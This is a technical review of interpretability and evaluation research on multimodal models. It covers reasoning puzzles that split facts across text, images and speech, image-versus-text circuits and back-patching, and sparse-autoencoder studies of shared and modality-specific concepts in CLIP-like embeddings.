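| Equivalence | 96.4 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.7 |
| Alternative | 97.0 | 86.0 | 83.9 | 98.7 |
| Entailment | 96.0 | 86.0 | 84.9 | 77.9–83.2 |
| Independence | 94.5 | 65.3 | 74.7 | 70.3 |
| Complementary | 94.6 | 73.2 | 82.4 | 52.0 |

(The paper prints 91.0 for the image-only equivalence average, but its four scores average 81.0. The range for entailment depends on which modality carries the last fact in the chain.)

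Independence gives the clearest evidence that the modality itself matters. When the distractors moved to the diagram and the speech but the useful fact stayed in the text and the puzzle was otherwise the same, average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 80.2%. Accuracy was 68.2% when the useful fact was in the speech and 62.5% when it was in the diagram. The models differed a lot. When only the distractors moved, MiniCPM's accuracy barely changed, from 91.2% to 91.0%, while Phi-4's dropped from 96.3% to 70.7%.

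Repeating a fact also lowered average accuracy compared with text alone, but the whole drop came from Baichuan and Phi-4, which lost 11.1 and 12.5 points. The other two models stayed within a point of their text-only scores.

The mixed condition beat text alone on average only in the alternative pattern. Wang and colleagues conclude that extra modalities help only when they supply independent routes to the answer. But the text-only condition had one usable fact and the mixed condition had three, so the gain of 1.7 points may come from the number of facts. Putting all three facts in the text would test this. The pattern may also let a model answer without using any facts. In the printed example, three rules lead to "clean" and only one leads to each of the other options, so a model could simply choose the most common conclusion.

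The entailment result has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues describe it as a failure to follow a chain of reasoning across modalities. In their example, Erin is bouncy, bright and friendly, and the rules lead from bouncy to bright, bright to friendly, and friendly to purple. The answer follows from "Erin is friendly" in one step, so the model doesn't have to carry anything from one modality to another. The drop may instead come from the additional facts and rules.

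Accuracy was lowest on complementary puzzles, which require all three facts. Three models scored at least 20 points below their worst single-modality result. Phi-4 scored only 0.9 points below its worst, a difference within sampling error.

One possible reason, based on the scores, is that the models take in only some of the facts. A model that takes in two of the three facts can rule out two of the four options, so guessing between the other two would score 50%. A model that takes in only one fact can rule out one option and would score 33% by guessing. Qwen scored 49.9%, MiniCPM 48.8% and Baichuan 30.2%. Other kinds of error could produce the same scores. The wrong answers would help to distinguish them, since each one corresponds to a particular missing fact. In the example, answering "soft" would suggest that the model missed "friendly", and so missed the modality that carried it. Wang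 and colleagues report only the accuracies, not which wrong answers the models chose.

The contradictory pattern has no single correct answer. Baichuan chose the answer from the diagram in 49.0% of cases and from the text in 33.7%, although it was much more accurate when a fact was in text (95.9%) than in a diagram (79.4%). Qwen most often chose the answer from the speech (44.6%), and MiniCPM and Phi-4 most often chose the one from the text (49.0% and 46.1%). Wang and colleagues interpret these choices as modality preferences that don't match the models' abilities.

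But the facts in these puzzles are compatible. Erin can be both tasty and purple, and the model has to choose only because of the answer format. In the printed example, Qwen found two of the three valid conclusions, noted that both followed from the rules, and picked one. The percentages therefore reflect missed facts and arbitrary choices as well as preferences.

### Two bottlenecks

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to two bottlenecks, which they studied with independence puzzles in Baichuan, Qwen and MiniCPM.

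They call one of them task composition. The models identified the facts almost perfectly when that was the only task, and reasoned well when the facts were in text, but did worse when they had to do both at once. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers asked a model to list all the facts before giving it the rules and the question. This shows that the model can extract the facts, but it doesn't show that combining two steps is the main difficulty, because listing the facts also puts them in text, which was already the model's best modality.

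In the printed example of this procedure, Qwen listed all three facts correctly and solved the puzzle, but it assigned every fact to the wrong modality. It labeled the fact from the diagram as text, the fact from the text as speech, and the fact from the speech as an image. A model can therefore use a fact correctly while misidentifying where it came from.

The other bottleneck is fusion. A linear probe could identify a fact's modality perfectly from the model's attention patterns. In Qwen, most of this signal was in the first four layers of the language model. Wang and colleagues then changed the attention temperature in those layers. A model converts attention scores sᵢ into weights proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), so a higher temperature T makes the weights more even. For two positions with scores of 2 and 0, raising T from 1 to 1.8 changes the weights from 0.88 and 0.12 to 0.75 and 0.25.

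Raising the attention temperature in the first four layers improved accuracy significantly, while changing it in the middle or late layers had little effect. This shows that early attention affects performance, which a probe alone couldn't have shown. It is weaker evidence that the problem is a bias between modalities, because a higher temperature evens out attention across all positions, including those within one modality.

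### The check on IsoBench

IsoBench, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2024, presents the same problem as text or as an image. The problems include mathematical functions, graphs and positions in board games. Wang and colleagues used it to test whether the result for repeated facts also holds outside their puzzles:

| Model | Image | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 58.6 | 67.1 | 61.5 |
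| Qwen | 57.6 | 68.1 | 66.2 |
| MiniCPM | 58.1 | 63.3 | 63.7 |
| Phi-4 | 60.3 | 66.2 | 63.1 |

Adding the image to the text lowered accuracy for three of the four models and raised it by 0.4 points for MiniCPM. This supports the claim that a redundant image rarely helps these models. Wang and colleagues call IsoBench a real-world benchmark, but its images mostly depict formal objects, so the result is weak evidence about photographs. IsoBench also covers only the equivalence pattern, so the large drop on complementary puzzles has no similar check.

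### Image and text circuits for the same task

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, examined the internals of models to investigate why their accuracy differs between images and text. They wrote text and image versions of five tasks and tested three models. The table gives text accuracy followed by image accuracy, in percent.

| Task | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma-3 12B |
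|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects in a list or picture | 79.3 / 70.9 | 49.3 / 66.1 | 89.3 / 73.4 |
| Solve a typed or drawn calculation | 99.2 / 67.6 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 99.0 / 87.5 |
| Name a colour by position in a CLEVR scene | 86.8 / 74.2 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 76.1 / 46.0 |
| Recall a fact about a person or landmark | 73.5 / 68.1 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 |
| Judge whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral | 97.4 / 92.6 | 98.3 / 69.7 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

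Text gave higher accuracy in all but two of the 15 comparisons, the exceptions being Pixtral's results on counting and naming colours. The two versions don't always give the model the same information. In the recall task, the text names an athlete, while the image version requires the model to recognise the person first. Arithmetic is a cleaner comparison because the image shows the calculation in large black type on a white background.

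For each task and modality, Nikankin and colleagues searched for a circuit whose components are attention heads or single neurons, each at a particular position in the prompt. The search has four steps:

1. Take a prompt with the answer r, such as a picture of three bananas, and a similar prompt with a different answer r′.
2. Estimate how much the model's preference for r over r′ would change if one component had the activation from the other prompt. There are too many components to replace individually, so gradients provide an approximation for all of them at once.
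3. Keep the components with the largest effects and replace all the rest with their activations from the other prompt.
4. Find the smallest set that preserves more than 80% of the model's original preference.

The measure in the last step is faithfulness,

F = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D is the score of r minus the score of r′. D_full comes from the intact model, D_circuit from the model with only the circuit intact, and D_none from the model after replacing every component. If these are 6, 4 and −6, the faithfulness is 10/12, or 83%.

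On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%. To compare them, Nikankin and colleagues divided each circuit into three parts: the positions that hold the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the positions that hold the question, and the final position, where the model produces the answer. They divided the number of components found in both circuits by the number found in either, then rescaled the result so that random circuits score 0 and identical ones score 1.

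The overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% at the question positions and 38% at the final position. The 12% is surprising because the question is text in both versions, but a difference in size between the circuits limits how high the overlap can be. For the colour task, Qwen's text circuit had 2% of the components and its image circuit had 8%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would be only 25% before rescaling. These sizes cover all positions, so the limit at the question positions may be different.

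For a better test of whether the parts have the same function, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged them between the text and image circuits. Faithfulness stayed high when they exchanged the question parts or the parts at the final position, but fell to the level of random components when they exchanged the data parts. The models therefore seem to process a picture and its text equivalent differently but use largely interchangeable components to process the question and answer it. The data result partly reflects a limit of the test. Image patches have no exact counterparts among words, so the researchers had to apply each exchanged component at every data position.

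### Moving image vectors to earlier layers

As an image passes through the layers, its vectors become more similar to those of the equivalent text. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that this happens too late, after the positions following the image have already collected information from it. To test this, they recorded the image vectors in a later layer during one run and inserted them into an earlier layer during another, a method they call back-patching.

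Back-patching raised image accuracy by 4.6 points on average and closed about 32% of the gap to text. The gain was 17.8 points for Pixtral on the sentiment task but only 0.3 for Qwen on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQA 2.0, back-patching also raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.2% for Qwen, from 62.2% to 66.2% for Pixtral and from 65.7% to 70.3% for Gemma.

The second run adds computation, which might help by itself. As a control, the researchers also applied back-patching to text prompts, which gave a smaller gain in roughly 79% of cases. The size of the improvement is less certain than its direction, because they tried many combinations of layers for every task and model and reported the best one, apparently choosing and scoring it on the same prompts. This selection alone would produce some gain.

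These circuits are further evidence against Agarwal's claim that multimodal models have no analogue to the circuits in language models. Yang and colleagues had assembled circuits by hand in one model, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found them automatically in three models and measured how much of the behaviour the circuits preserved. But each task puts all the facts in one modality, so the study doesn't show whether a model has separable circuits when the facts come from both, as in Agarwal's example of an X-ray and a clinical report.

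### Small transformers trained from scratch

Existing models have usually learned far more from text than from images, which makes it hard to know whether their preference for text comes from the modality or from the training. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) controlled the training by using two-layer transformers and generated data. In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

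Each prompt has eight examples, each with a vector of 64 numbers from the first modality, a vector of 32 numbers from the second and a label. The prompt ends with an unlabelled pair of vectors, and the model has to find a matching example and copy its label. The vectors represent text and images only in the abstract. In the main tests, the classes are new to the model or have different labels from those in training, so it can't rely on memorised labels.

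The researchers trained the model on the first modality, then introduced the second. The first stage used 8,192 classes, but 256 classes in the second modality were enough for high accuracy. They explain that the model learns to copy labels from examples in the first stage, and only needs to learn to connect new vectors to this mechanism in the second.

The asymmetry reversed when they trained on both modalities together from the start. With each class appearing four times in a prompt, accuracy was 56–59% when the second modality had 2,048 classes, regardless of how many the first had, and 88–96% when the second had 8,192. The reversal probably happened because each label came immediately after the second modality's vector, which made that vector easier to use. A model can therefore rely on one modality because of the order of training and the arrangement of the prompt, even when the modality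 itself has no advantage.

Huang and colleagues also replaced one modality with zeros after the two-stage training. Accuracy fell from 96.7% to 33.6% without the second modality and to 6.3% without the first. They conclude that the model combines both, although the information is largely redundant and a vector from either modality would be enough to find a matching example.

The exact numbers are harder to interpret. In the default setting, a prompt contains two classes with four examples each, so copying a label at random should be right about half the time. Both results are below that, and 6.3% matches random guessing among all 16 labels. The zeros may have disrupted the copying mechanism as well as removing information. Madaan and colleagues chose random replacements over blank images to avoid this kind of problem.

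The copying mechanism does seem to exist in a larger model. Huang and colleagues found that many of the attention heads involved in Qwen2.5-VL-3B were also important for copying in the text-only model it was built on. Switching off ten of these heads reduced accuracy from 74% to 56% on a task where chance is 50%. The test had only 50 questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Removing a concept from one training task

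*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford, studied how knowledge moves between image understanding and image generation. In understanding, the model receives an image and produces a caption or an answer. In generation, it receives text and produces an image.

The researchers rendered about a million CLEVR scenes. They removed one concept, such as yellow, from the training data for one task but kept it in the data for the other, then tested whether the model could transfer it to the first task. They compared this model with one that had seen the concept in both tasks and one that had seen it in neither. The concepts covered colour, shape, size, number and spatial relations, with 100 test items for each.

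Colours and shapes didn't transfer in either direction. A model that had answered questions about yellow objects couldn't draw one, and a model that had drawn yellow objects couldn't name their colour. For size, number and spatial relations, learning to understand a concept helped the model to generate it. Learning to generate a concept helped the model to understand it only for number, and only slightly.

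The model may have failed to name colours because removing yellow from the understanding task also removed the word "yellow" from every caption and answer, so it never practised producing that word. The test counted a response as correct only if the model produced it, so the model might have distinguished yellow from other colours and still failed. Asking whether two objects have the same colour would test this.

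A follow-up experiment supports that possibility. The researchers restored the missing colours and shapes to the training data and tracked how quickly the models learned them. Models that had generated a concept learned to understand it faster than models that had never encountered it. Their accuracy, averaged over the retraining period, was 0.133 to 0.273 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that had understood a colour had almost no advantage in learning to generate it, and those that had understood a shape had only a small one.

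Understanding helps generation more than the reverse when the model has to use a concept immediately, but generation helps understanding more when the model can train further. The type of concept may also explain this difference, because the first result is for size, number and relations and the second is for colour and shape. All runs used the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

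### Modality directions and artificial inputs

The experiments on circuits and back-patching compare image and text vectors position by position. A simpler approach is to summarise the difference between the modalities as a single direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, subtract the average image vector from the average text vector and scale the result to length 1. If v is this direction and h is one of the model's internal vectors, then

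h − (h · v)v

is the same vector without its component along v.

They removed this component while models worked on text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy on a navigation task fell by 27.6 points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. The model seems to use something it learned from images even when all the facts are in text. We therefore can't infer which kind of representation the model used to process a fact just from whether the fact appeared in an image or in text.

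The result depends on how researchers construct the direction. The usual version worked in nine of the ten models. In Chameleon-30B, the only version with a causal effect was one that Zhang and colleagues calculated from full input sequences, which are closer to what the model normally receives. In Emu3, a direction from the model's table of token vectors didn't work, but one from its internal vectors did. If Zhang and colleagues had tried only the versions that failed, they might have concluded that these models don't use visual information for text problems.

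Zhang and colleagues report that the directions stayed essentially the same when real photographs replaced synthetic images, so artificial images aren't necessarily the problem. But the exceptions show that a direction taken from one convenient set of tokens may not represent how a model processes images, so researchers need to check it against realistic inputs for each model.

### Models released in 2026

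The models that Wang and colleagues tested are small and date from 2024 and 2025. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) provides some evidence about newer ones. Javadov and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and eight open models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, mainly to find out whether models can predict how a missing input would affect their answers.

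A model first received one input, gave an answer, and stated what it would answer with the other input as well. The researchers then supplied both and checked. They used film genres (a plot summary and a poster), two IsoBench tasks, and driving questions with the camera views divided into two groups:

| Task | Answers that models expected to change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | at most 9.6% | 70.1% |
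| IsoBench: maximum flow in a graph | 0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | at most 9.6% | 28.7% |
| IsoBench: odd or even functions | 0% | 7.4% |

These figures are medians across models and missing inputs. In 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, more answers changed than the model had predicted. In the other two, none changed. The prompts for the initial and final answers were worded differently, which may explain some of the changes.

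The prompts also included a cue that repeating an answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. When Javadov and colleagues removed this cue for two models, the median predicted change for film genres rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across four alternative wordings, the actual changes still exceeded the predicted ones in 52 of 64 cases. A model's statements about which input it needs are therefore poor evidence of how much each modality contributes.

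In IsoBench, the text and the image contain the same information, so a model that used both equally well would give the same answer with either one. However, adding the text changed up to 82% of a model's answers. In 88.3% of cases on the maximum-flow task, models output the claim that either input alone would have led to the same answer as both together, but this was true in only 54.6%.

At least some models from 2026 therefore still treat the same facts differently depending on the modality. But these results pool models from 2 billion parameters up to commercial ones, so they don't show how much of the problem remains in the strongest models. They also measure whether answers change, not whether they become more accurate. Testing whether newer models still fail when combining facts from several modalities would require something like the complementary puzzles, where Qwen2.5-Omni scored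 98.8% with all the facts in text but 49.9% with one in each modality.

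## 2026: testing sparse autoencoders on planted image, text and shared concepts

A linear probe can only test for factors that researchers have already labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its own features from a model's internal vectors without labels. Researchers then have to work out whether each feature represents something in images, something in text, or a concept that both can express. In CLIP-like models, sparse autoencoders often learn one feature for a concept in photographs and another for the same concept in captions. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, and Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, used planted concepts to investigate whether this separation exists in the model or is produced by the autoencoder, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

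### The modality gap

CLIP's training makes a photograph more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but images and texts still form separate clusters. Researchers call this separation the modality gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured it in six CLIP-like models after scaling the models' output vectors (embeddings) to length 1. On photographs and captions from the COCO collection, the average image embedding and the average text embedding were 0.72 to 1.05 apart. The models nevertheless ranked the correct match first among 256 candidates 71–81% of the time.

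A gap of this size need not interfere with matching. Suppose every embedding has 0.8 units of content and 0.6 units along a direction shared by all embeddings of its type, image or text. If the two shared directions are perpendicular to each other and to the content, and the content averages to zero, the image and text clusters are 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 apart, close to the gap of 0.82 in the smaller of the two original CLIP models. A matching pair still has a similarity of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and an unrelated pair has 0, so the offsets don't affect which text matches an image best.

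### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Researchers use sparse autoencoders because they suspect that a model represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) defines this idea, the linear representation hypothesis, as the claim that each embedding is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular concept directions. Under this hypothesis, there are far more directions than dimensions, and only a few have a nonzero weight in any one embedding.

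A common kind of sparse autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the embedding, z lists how active each feature is, and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training adjusts the two matrices and the bias b to reduce the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². Other versions replace TopK with a penalty on the sum of the activations. Nothing in either objective refers to concepts or modalities.

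Dhimoïla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder that Costa and colleagues had based on an older algorithm, matching pursuit. It picks the feature whose direction best matches the embedding, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps.

Researchers usually train one autoencoder on images and texts together. If the same feature is active for photographs of dogs and for captions about dogs, they can treat it as the model's concept of a dog and use it to compare or edit inputs of either kind. If the features are separate, they need to work out which ones correspond.

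### Scores that sort features by modality

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, which they first posted in February 2025, introduced the Modality Dominance Score. For M image-text pairs, the score of feature d is

R(d) = (1/M) Σᵢ |z_img,i(d)| / (|z_img,i(d)| + |z_txt,i(d)|)

If the feature activates at 0.3 for an image and 0.1 for its caption, that pair contributes 0.75. A feature counts as image-dominant if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean across features, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. These cutoffs are relative, so even a model whose features all scored between 0.49 and 0.51 would usually have some of each type.

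By this measure, 82% of CLIP's own dimensions are cross-modal, compared with 34% of the features in a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP. To test the labels, Yan and colleagues deleted dimensions from CLIP's embeddings and trained a classifier on the rest. Deleting 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on images from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random ones lowered it to 75.7%. Deleting 554 text-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on texts from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random ones. The labels seem somewhat informative, but deleting dimensions by label lowered accuracy by at most one point more than deleting them at random. Only 44 of the 1,024 dimensions in this test counted as cross-modal, although Yan and colleagues describe cross-modal features as the majority.

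Dhimoïla and colleagues use a similar score based on energy, the average squared activation of a feature:

μ = E_img / (E_img + E_txt)

They call a feature bimodal if μ is between 0.05 and 0.95, and unimodal otherwise.

Neither score measures whether a feature has the same meaning in both modalities. A feature that is active for photographs of dogs and, equally often and strongly, for captions about tax would score about 0.5 on both and look shared. A feature that does have the same meaning in both can also look image-only. If the sky is visible in half of all photographs but only 2% of captions mention it, a single sky feature that is equally strong whenever it is active has μ = 0.5/0.52 = 0.96 and counts as image-only.

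In 2025, Papadimitriou and colleagues reported that the same concept often activates different features in images and texts, even though CLIP's training rewards similarity between matching images and texts. Researchers now call this modality split. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found a related problem in Qwen2.5-VL, which is outside the CLIP family. A feature for a park bench, for example, could also be active on patches of grass. Features in layer 15 scored 0.87 for text but 0.49 for images on a measure of how coherent a feature's inputs are. Some features may fail to match across modalities because their image activations are noisy. Training the autoencoder to treat related patches as a group raised the share of features with consistent explanations in both modalities by 4.3% in layer 5.

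### Two dictionaries for the same embeddings

The autoencoder's objective also leaves room for modality split to be an accident. Take the earlier example and write each embedding as three numbers: the content, the image offset and the text offset. A picture of a dog is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the word "dog" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). At least two dictionaries reproduce both exactly:

| Dictionary | Image of a dog | The word "dog" |
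|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 × (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 × (0.8, 0, 0.6) |
| Shared | 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 1, 0) | 0.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 0, 1) |

The split dictionary has an image feature and a text feature but no shared feature. The shared dictionary has a dog feature that is active for both image and text, plus one feature for each offset. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so this measure can't be used to choose between them.

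Sparsity can favour either the split dictionary or the shared one, depending on the settings. The split dictionary needs one active feature per embedding and the shared one needs two, so a strict limit on active features favours the split. But with 100 concepts that all have the same two offsets, the split dictionary needs 200 features and the shared one only 102, so a limit on dictionary size favours sharing. Matching pursuit may also favour the split. If both kinds of feature are available, its first step picks (0.8, 0.6, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with the image embedding, over (1, 0, 0), which has a similarity of 0.8.

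In *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) proved that, under mild conditions, if a split dictionary reproduces a set of image-text pairs, there is another dictionary that reproduces them and gives the two members of every pair overlapping activations. If the split dictionary has p features and reproduces n pairs with at most K active features per embedding, the other has p + n features and needs at most K + 1 active. The guarantee is fairly weak because it allows one new feature for every pair in the data, and these features need not represent general concepts.

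Kaushik and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training objective that is smaller when an image and its caption use the same features. For each feature, they square the image and text activations, add the squares and take the square root. The penalty is the sum of these values over all features. If an image and its caption each activate one feature with a value of 1, the penalty is √2 ≈ 1.41 when they use the same feature and 2 when they use different ones.

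### Planted dictionaries and the Iso-Energy assumption

Dhimoïla and colleagues generated embeddings that can be reproduced exactly with either of two known dictionaries, one split and one shared. The data contain image-only, text-only and shared concepts in a 1:1:4 ratio. Each shared concept consists of a common direction, an image-specific correction and a text-specific correction. The shared dictionary lists these parts as three separate features. The split dictionary has two features for each shared concept, one combining the common direction with the image correction and the other combining it with the text correction. An embedding has 20 active features in the split dictionary and 39 in the shared one.

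The parameter τ₁ sets the weight of the common direction, and each correction has weight 1 − τ₁. At τ₁ = 0.999, the corrections almost vanish, so the designers treat the shared dictionary as correct. They treat the split dictionary as correct when τ₁ is much lower. Between these extremes, the choice is conventional because both dictionaries describe the same data.

To choose between dictionaries, they introduce the Iso-Energy assumption: a concept that is truly shared has the same average squared activation in images and in texts. They apply it by adding a small reward for similarity between the activations of an image and those of its caption:

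loss = reconstruction error − β × (average cosine similarity of matching activations)

The reward is stricter than the assumption, because a feature that represents dogs in images and tax in captions can have equal energy in both modalities without making matching pairs more similar. Dhimoïla and colleagues present the assumption as needing no matched examples, but the training method needs them.

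They compared an ordinary autoencoder with an aligned one, which includes the reward. The first measure in the table is the distance between the learned and true feature directions. The second is the average similarity between learned and true activations, after pairing each learned feature with a true one.

| Planted data | Autoencoder | Distance from true directions | Match with true activations |
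|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text versions differ | Ordinary | 0.197 | 0.83 |
| Image and text versions differ | Aligned | 0.185 | 0.81 |
| Versions nearly identical | Ordinary | 0.396 | 0.29 |
| Versions nearly identical | Aligned | 0.184 | 0.52 |

When the versions differed, the reward had little effect, so it didn't create false shared features. When they were nearly identical, it helped a lot. In that case, an ordinary autoencoder can learn two copies of one direction, one for images and one for texts. This doesn't worsen reconstruction or sparsity as long as the dictionary has room for the copies, but the aligned autoencoder loses the reward if it does the same. A match of 0.52 is still far from full recovery. The aligned autoencoder found roughly the right directions but often used them at the wrong times or strengths.

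### What the aligned autoencoder found in CLIP-like models

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained both kinds of autoencoder on a million embeddings from each of six models. In the aligned versions, most features were bimodal, and a few very strong ones were active for only one modality. The strong text-only features had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with one another and were never active together, so they behave like slight variations on a single offset, like the 0.6 in the dog example.

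Removing all the unimodal features merged the image and text clusters. According to the abstract, this doesn't harm performance. That is roughly true for five of the models, whose rate of correct first matches fell by at most 2.1 percentage points. The rate fell by 12.5 points in the smaller CLIP model, so some of its unimodal features still contributed to matching.

The bimodal features were also useful for editing. Adding the embedding of the text "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a red shoe should give the embedding of a blue shoe, but it also adds the text's own offset. In SigLIP2, a classifier distinguished these sums from real image embeddings with 99% accuracy. When the researchers added only the bimodal part of the text embedding, accuracy fell to 61% (chance is 50%), and retrieval of the correct images improved slightly.

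It is less clear that the reward explains the contrast between the two kinds of autoencoder. Dhimoïla and colleagues calculate a ratio, ρ, of the image-text alignment involving bimodal features to the alignment involving only unimodal ones. In the smaller CLIP model, adding the reward to a matching-pursuit autoencoder raised ρ from 0.33 to 4.23, but 0.33 was the lowest ρ of the five ordinary types they tested. A TopK autoencoder without the reward reached 1.98. With a larger dictionary and 50 active features instead of 20, another ordinary type reached 2.71, while the aligned autoencoder reached 2.69. The type of autoencoder and its settings can therefore matter as much as the assumption about shared concepts.

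On CLIP, a reward weight β below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and one above 0.001 produced features that were active for every input. Such features make matching activations similar without representing anything.

### Planted concepts with an adjustable angle

Lee and colleagues question whether a shared concept has the same direction in both modalities. If the directions differ, an autoencoder needs two features to reconstruct the concept accurately, and modality split correctly describes the model.

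The test used 2,048 planted concepts: 1,024 shared, 512 found only in images and 512 found only in texts. The embeddings have 256 dimensions, so the concepts' directions can't all be perpendicular, but the cosine similarity between directions of different concepts stays within ±0.30. Each concept has a 1% chance of being present, with a random strength, so an image contains about 15 concepts on average. The image's embedding is the weighted sum of their image directions plus some noise. The matching text has the same strengths for the shared concepts but uses their text directions. The designers set the angle between the image and text directions of each shared concept.

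They trained one shared autoencoder with 8,192 features, or two separate ones with 4,096 each, on 50,000 pairs. To measure recovery, they fed each true direction into the autoencoder and calculated the squared error of the reconstruction. If the image and text directions have a cosine similarity of ρ (unrelated to the ratio above) and one feature has to represent both, the best it can do is point halfway between them. The error for each is then (1 − ρ)/2:

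| Angle between versions | Cosine distance (1 − ρ) | Error with one feature for both | Error with a feature for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26° | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 46° | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

These values are theoretical, and Lee and colleagues plot the trained autoencoders' errors without listing them. At 0°, the shared autoencoder recovered the directions better than the separate ones, probably because it could learn each shared direction from both images and texts. When the directions were close but not identical, it tended to merge them and had higher errors than the separate autoencoders.

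That merging is a little surprising, because the shared autoencoder had 8,192 features and the data contain only 3,072 distinct directions. Lee and colleagues prove that, with enough features and very sparse concepts, giving each direction its own feature minimises the reconstruction error. They suggest that many features go unused in practice, which would leave fewer available to represent separate directions. The proof also assumes that only one feature is active at a time, whereas the experiments allowed 16.

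### Does alignment have to cost accuracy?

Lee and colleagues also analyse what happens when training rewards matching activations. They take a single concept and give the reward a weight λ. Two separate features reconstruct both directions perfectly but earn no reward, so their total cost is 0. One merged feature has a total error of 1 − ρ and earns λ(1 + ρ)/2. Merging is therefore cheaper once

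λ > 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

At 60°, this threshold is 2/3. Above it, the two activations match, but the feature points in neither correct direction. Lee and colleagues conclude that such rewards improve alignment but worsen reconstruction.

The proof again assumes only one active feature per embedding, which excludes the shared dictionary in the dog example. With two active features, that dictionary has no reconstruction error and is still rewarded, because the dog feature is active for both the image and the word. The trade-off comes partly from the limit on active features. It was also hard to avoid in the experiments, because an embedding contained about 15 concepts and the autoencoder could use only 16 features.

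Lee and colleagues propose training separate autoencoders for images and text and matching their features afterwards. They calculate the correlation between the activations of each image feature and each text feature across matching image-text pairs, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This changes the order of the text features but not their directions. On planted data with an angle of 60°, the method had lower errors in both recovery and alignment than either reward-based method. Increasing the weight of the Iso-Energy reward improved alignment but worsened recovery, as the theory predicts.

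### Image and text directions in real models

The true directions in a real model are unknown, so Lee and colleagues estimated them with separate autoencoders for images and texts. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, image and text features that were active for the same image-text pairs tended to have closer directions, but the distances didn't cluster near zero. The researchers also selected features using 65 human-labelled object categories from COCO, without relying on which features were active together. The average cosine distance between the image and text features for the same category was 0.51, an angle of about 61°.

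Some of this distance could be estimation error. Two image autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values gave directions 0.17 apart on average, as did two text autoencoders. The average distance between image and text features was 0.56, so random variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain most of it. But the image-text distance fell to about 0.34 for pairs where both features were among the most stable 10%, and to about 0.27 for the most stable 5%. The image and text directions may actually be considerably closer than the overall average of 0.56, unless stable features are also the ones CLIP aligned best.

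The matching method gave mixed results on practical tasks. The table shows results for the smaller CLIP model. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO cases in which the correct partner ranked first, and classification is accuracy on ImageNet using text labels.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Image-to-text retrieval | Text-to-image retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared autoencoder | 0.090 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 15.7 |
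| With Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| With Kaushik and colleagues' term | 0.105 | 7.1 | 4.3 | 26.6 |
| Separate, then matched | 0.089 | 16.0 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

Matching afterwards clearly improved retrieval. Kaushik and colleagues' term did better on classification in all four models tested, and by 11.5 points in the largest OpenCLIP model. Even the best feature pairing linked the independently selected image and text features for only 29 of the 65 object categories, compared with 16 for the ordinary shared autoencoder and 18 with the Iso-Energy reward.

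Lee and colleagues also replaced the one-to-one pairing with a rotation that can mix features, and image-to-text retrieval rose from 18.7% to 25.5%. Some gain is unsurprising because a rotation has more freedom than a one-to-one pairing, but the result also suggests that many concepts don't correspond to exactly one image feature and one text feature.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The disagreement comes down to different assumptions about the same embeddings:

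| | Dhimoïla and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a shared concept | The same in both modalities | Can differ between modalities |
| Reason for modality split | Reconstruction doesn't determine the dictionary | Two directions need two features |
| Explanation of the modality gap | Separate image-only and text-only features | At least one concept has different directions |
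| Proposed method | One autoencoder with a reward for alignment | Two autoencoders, matched afterwards |

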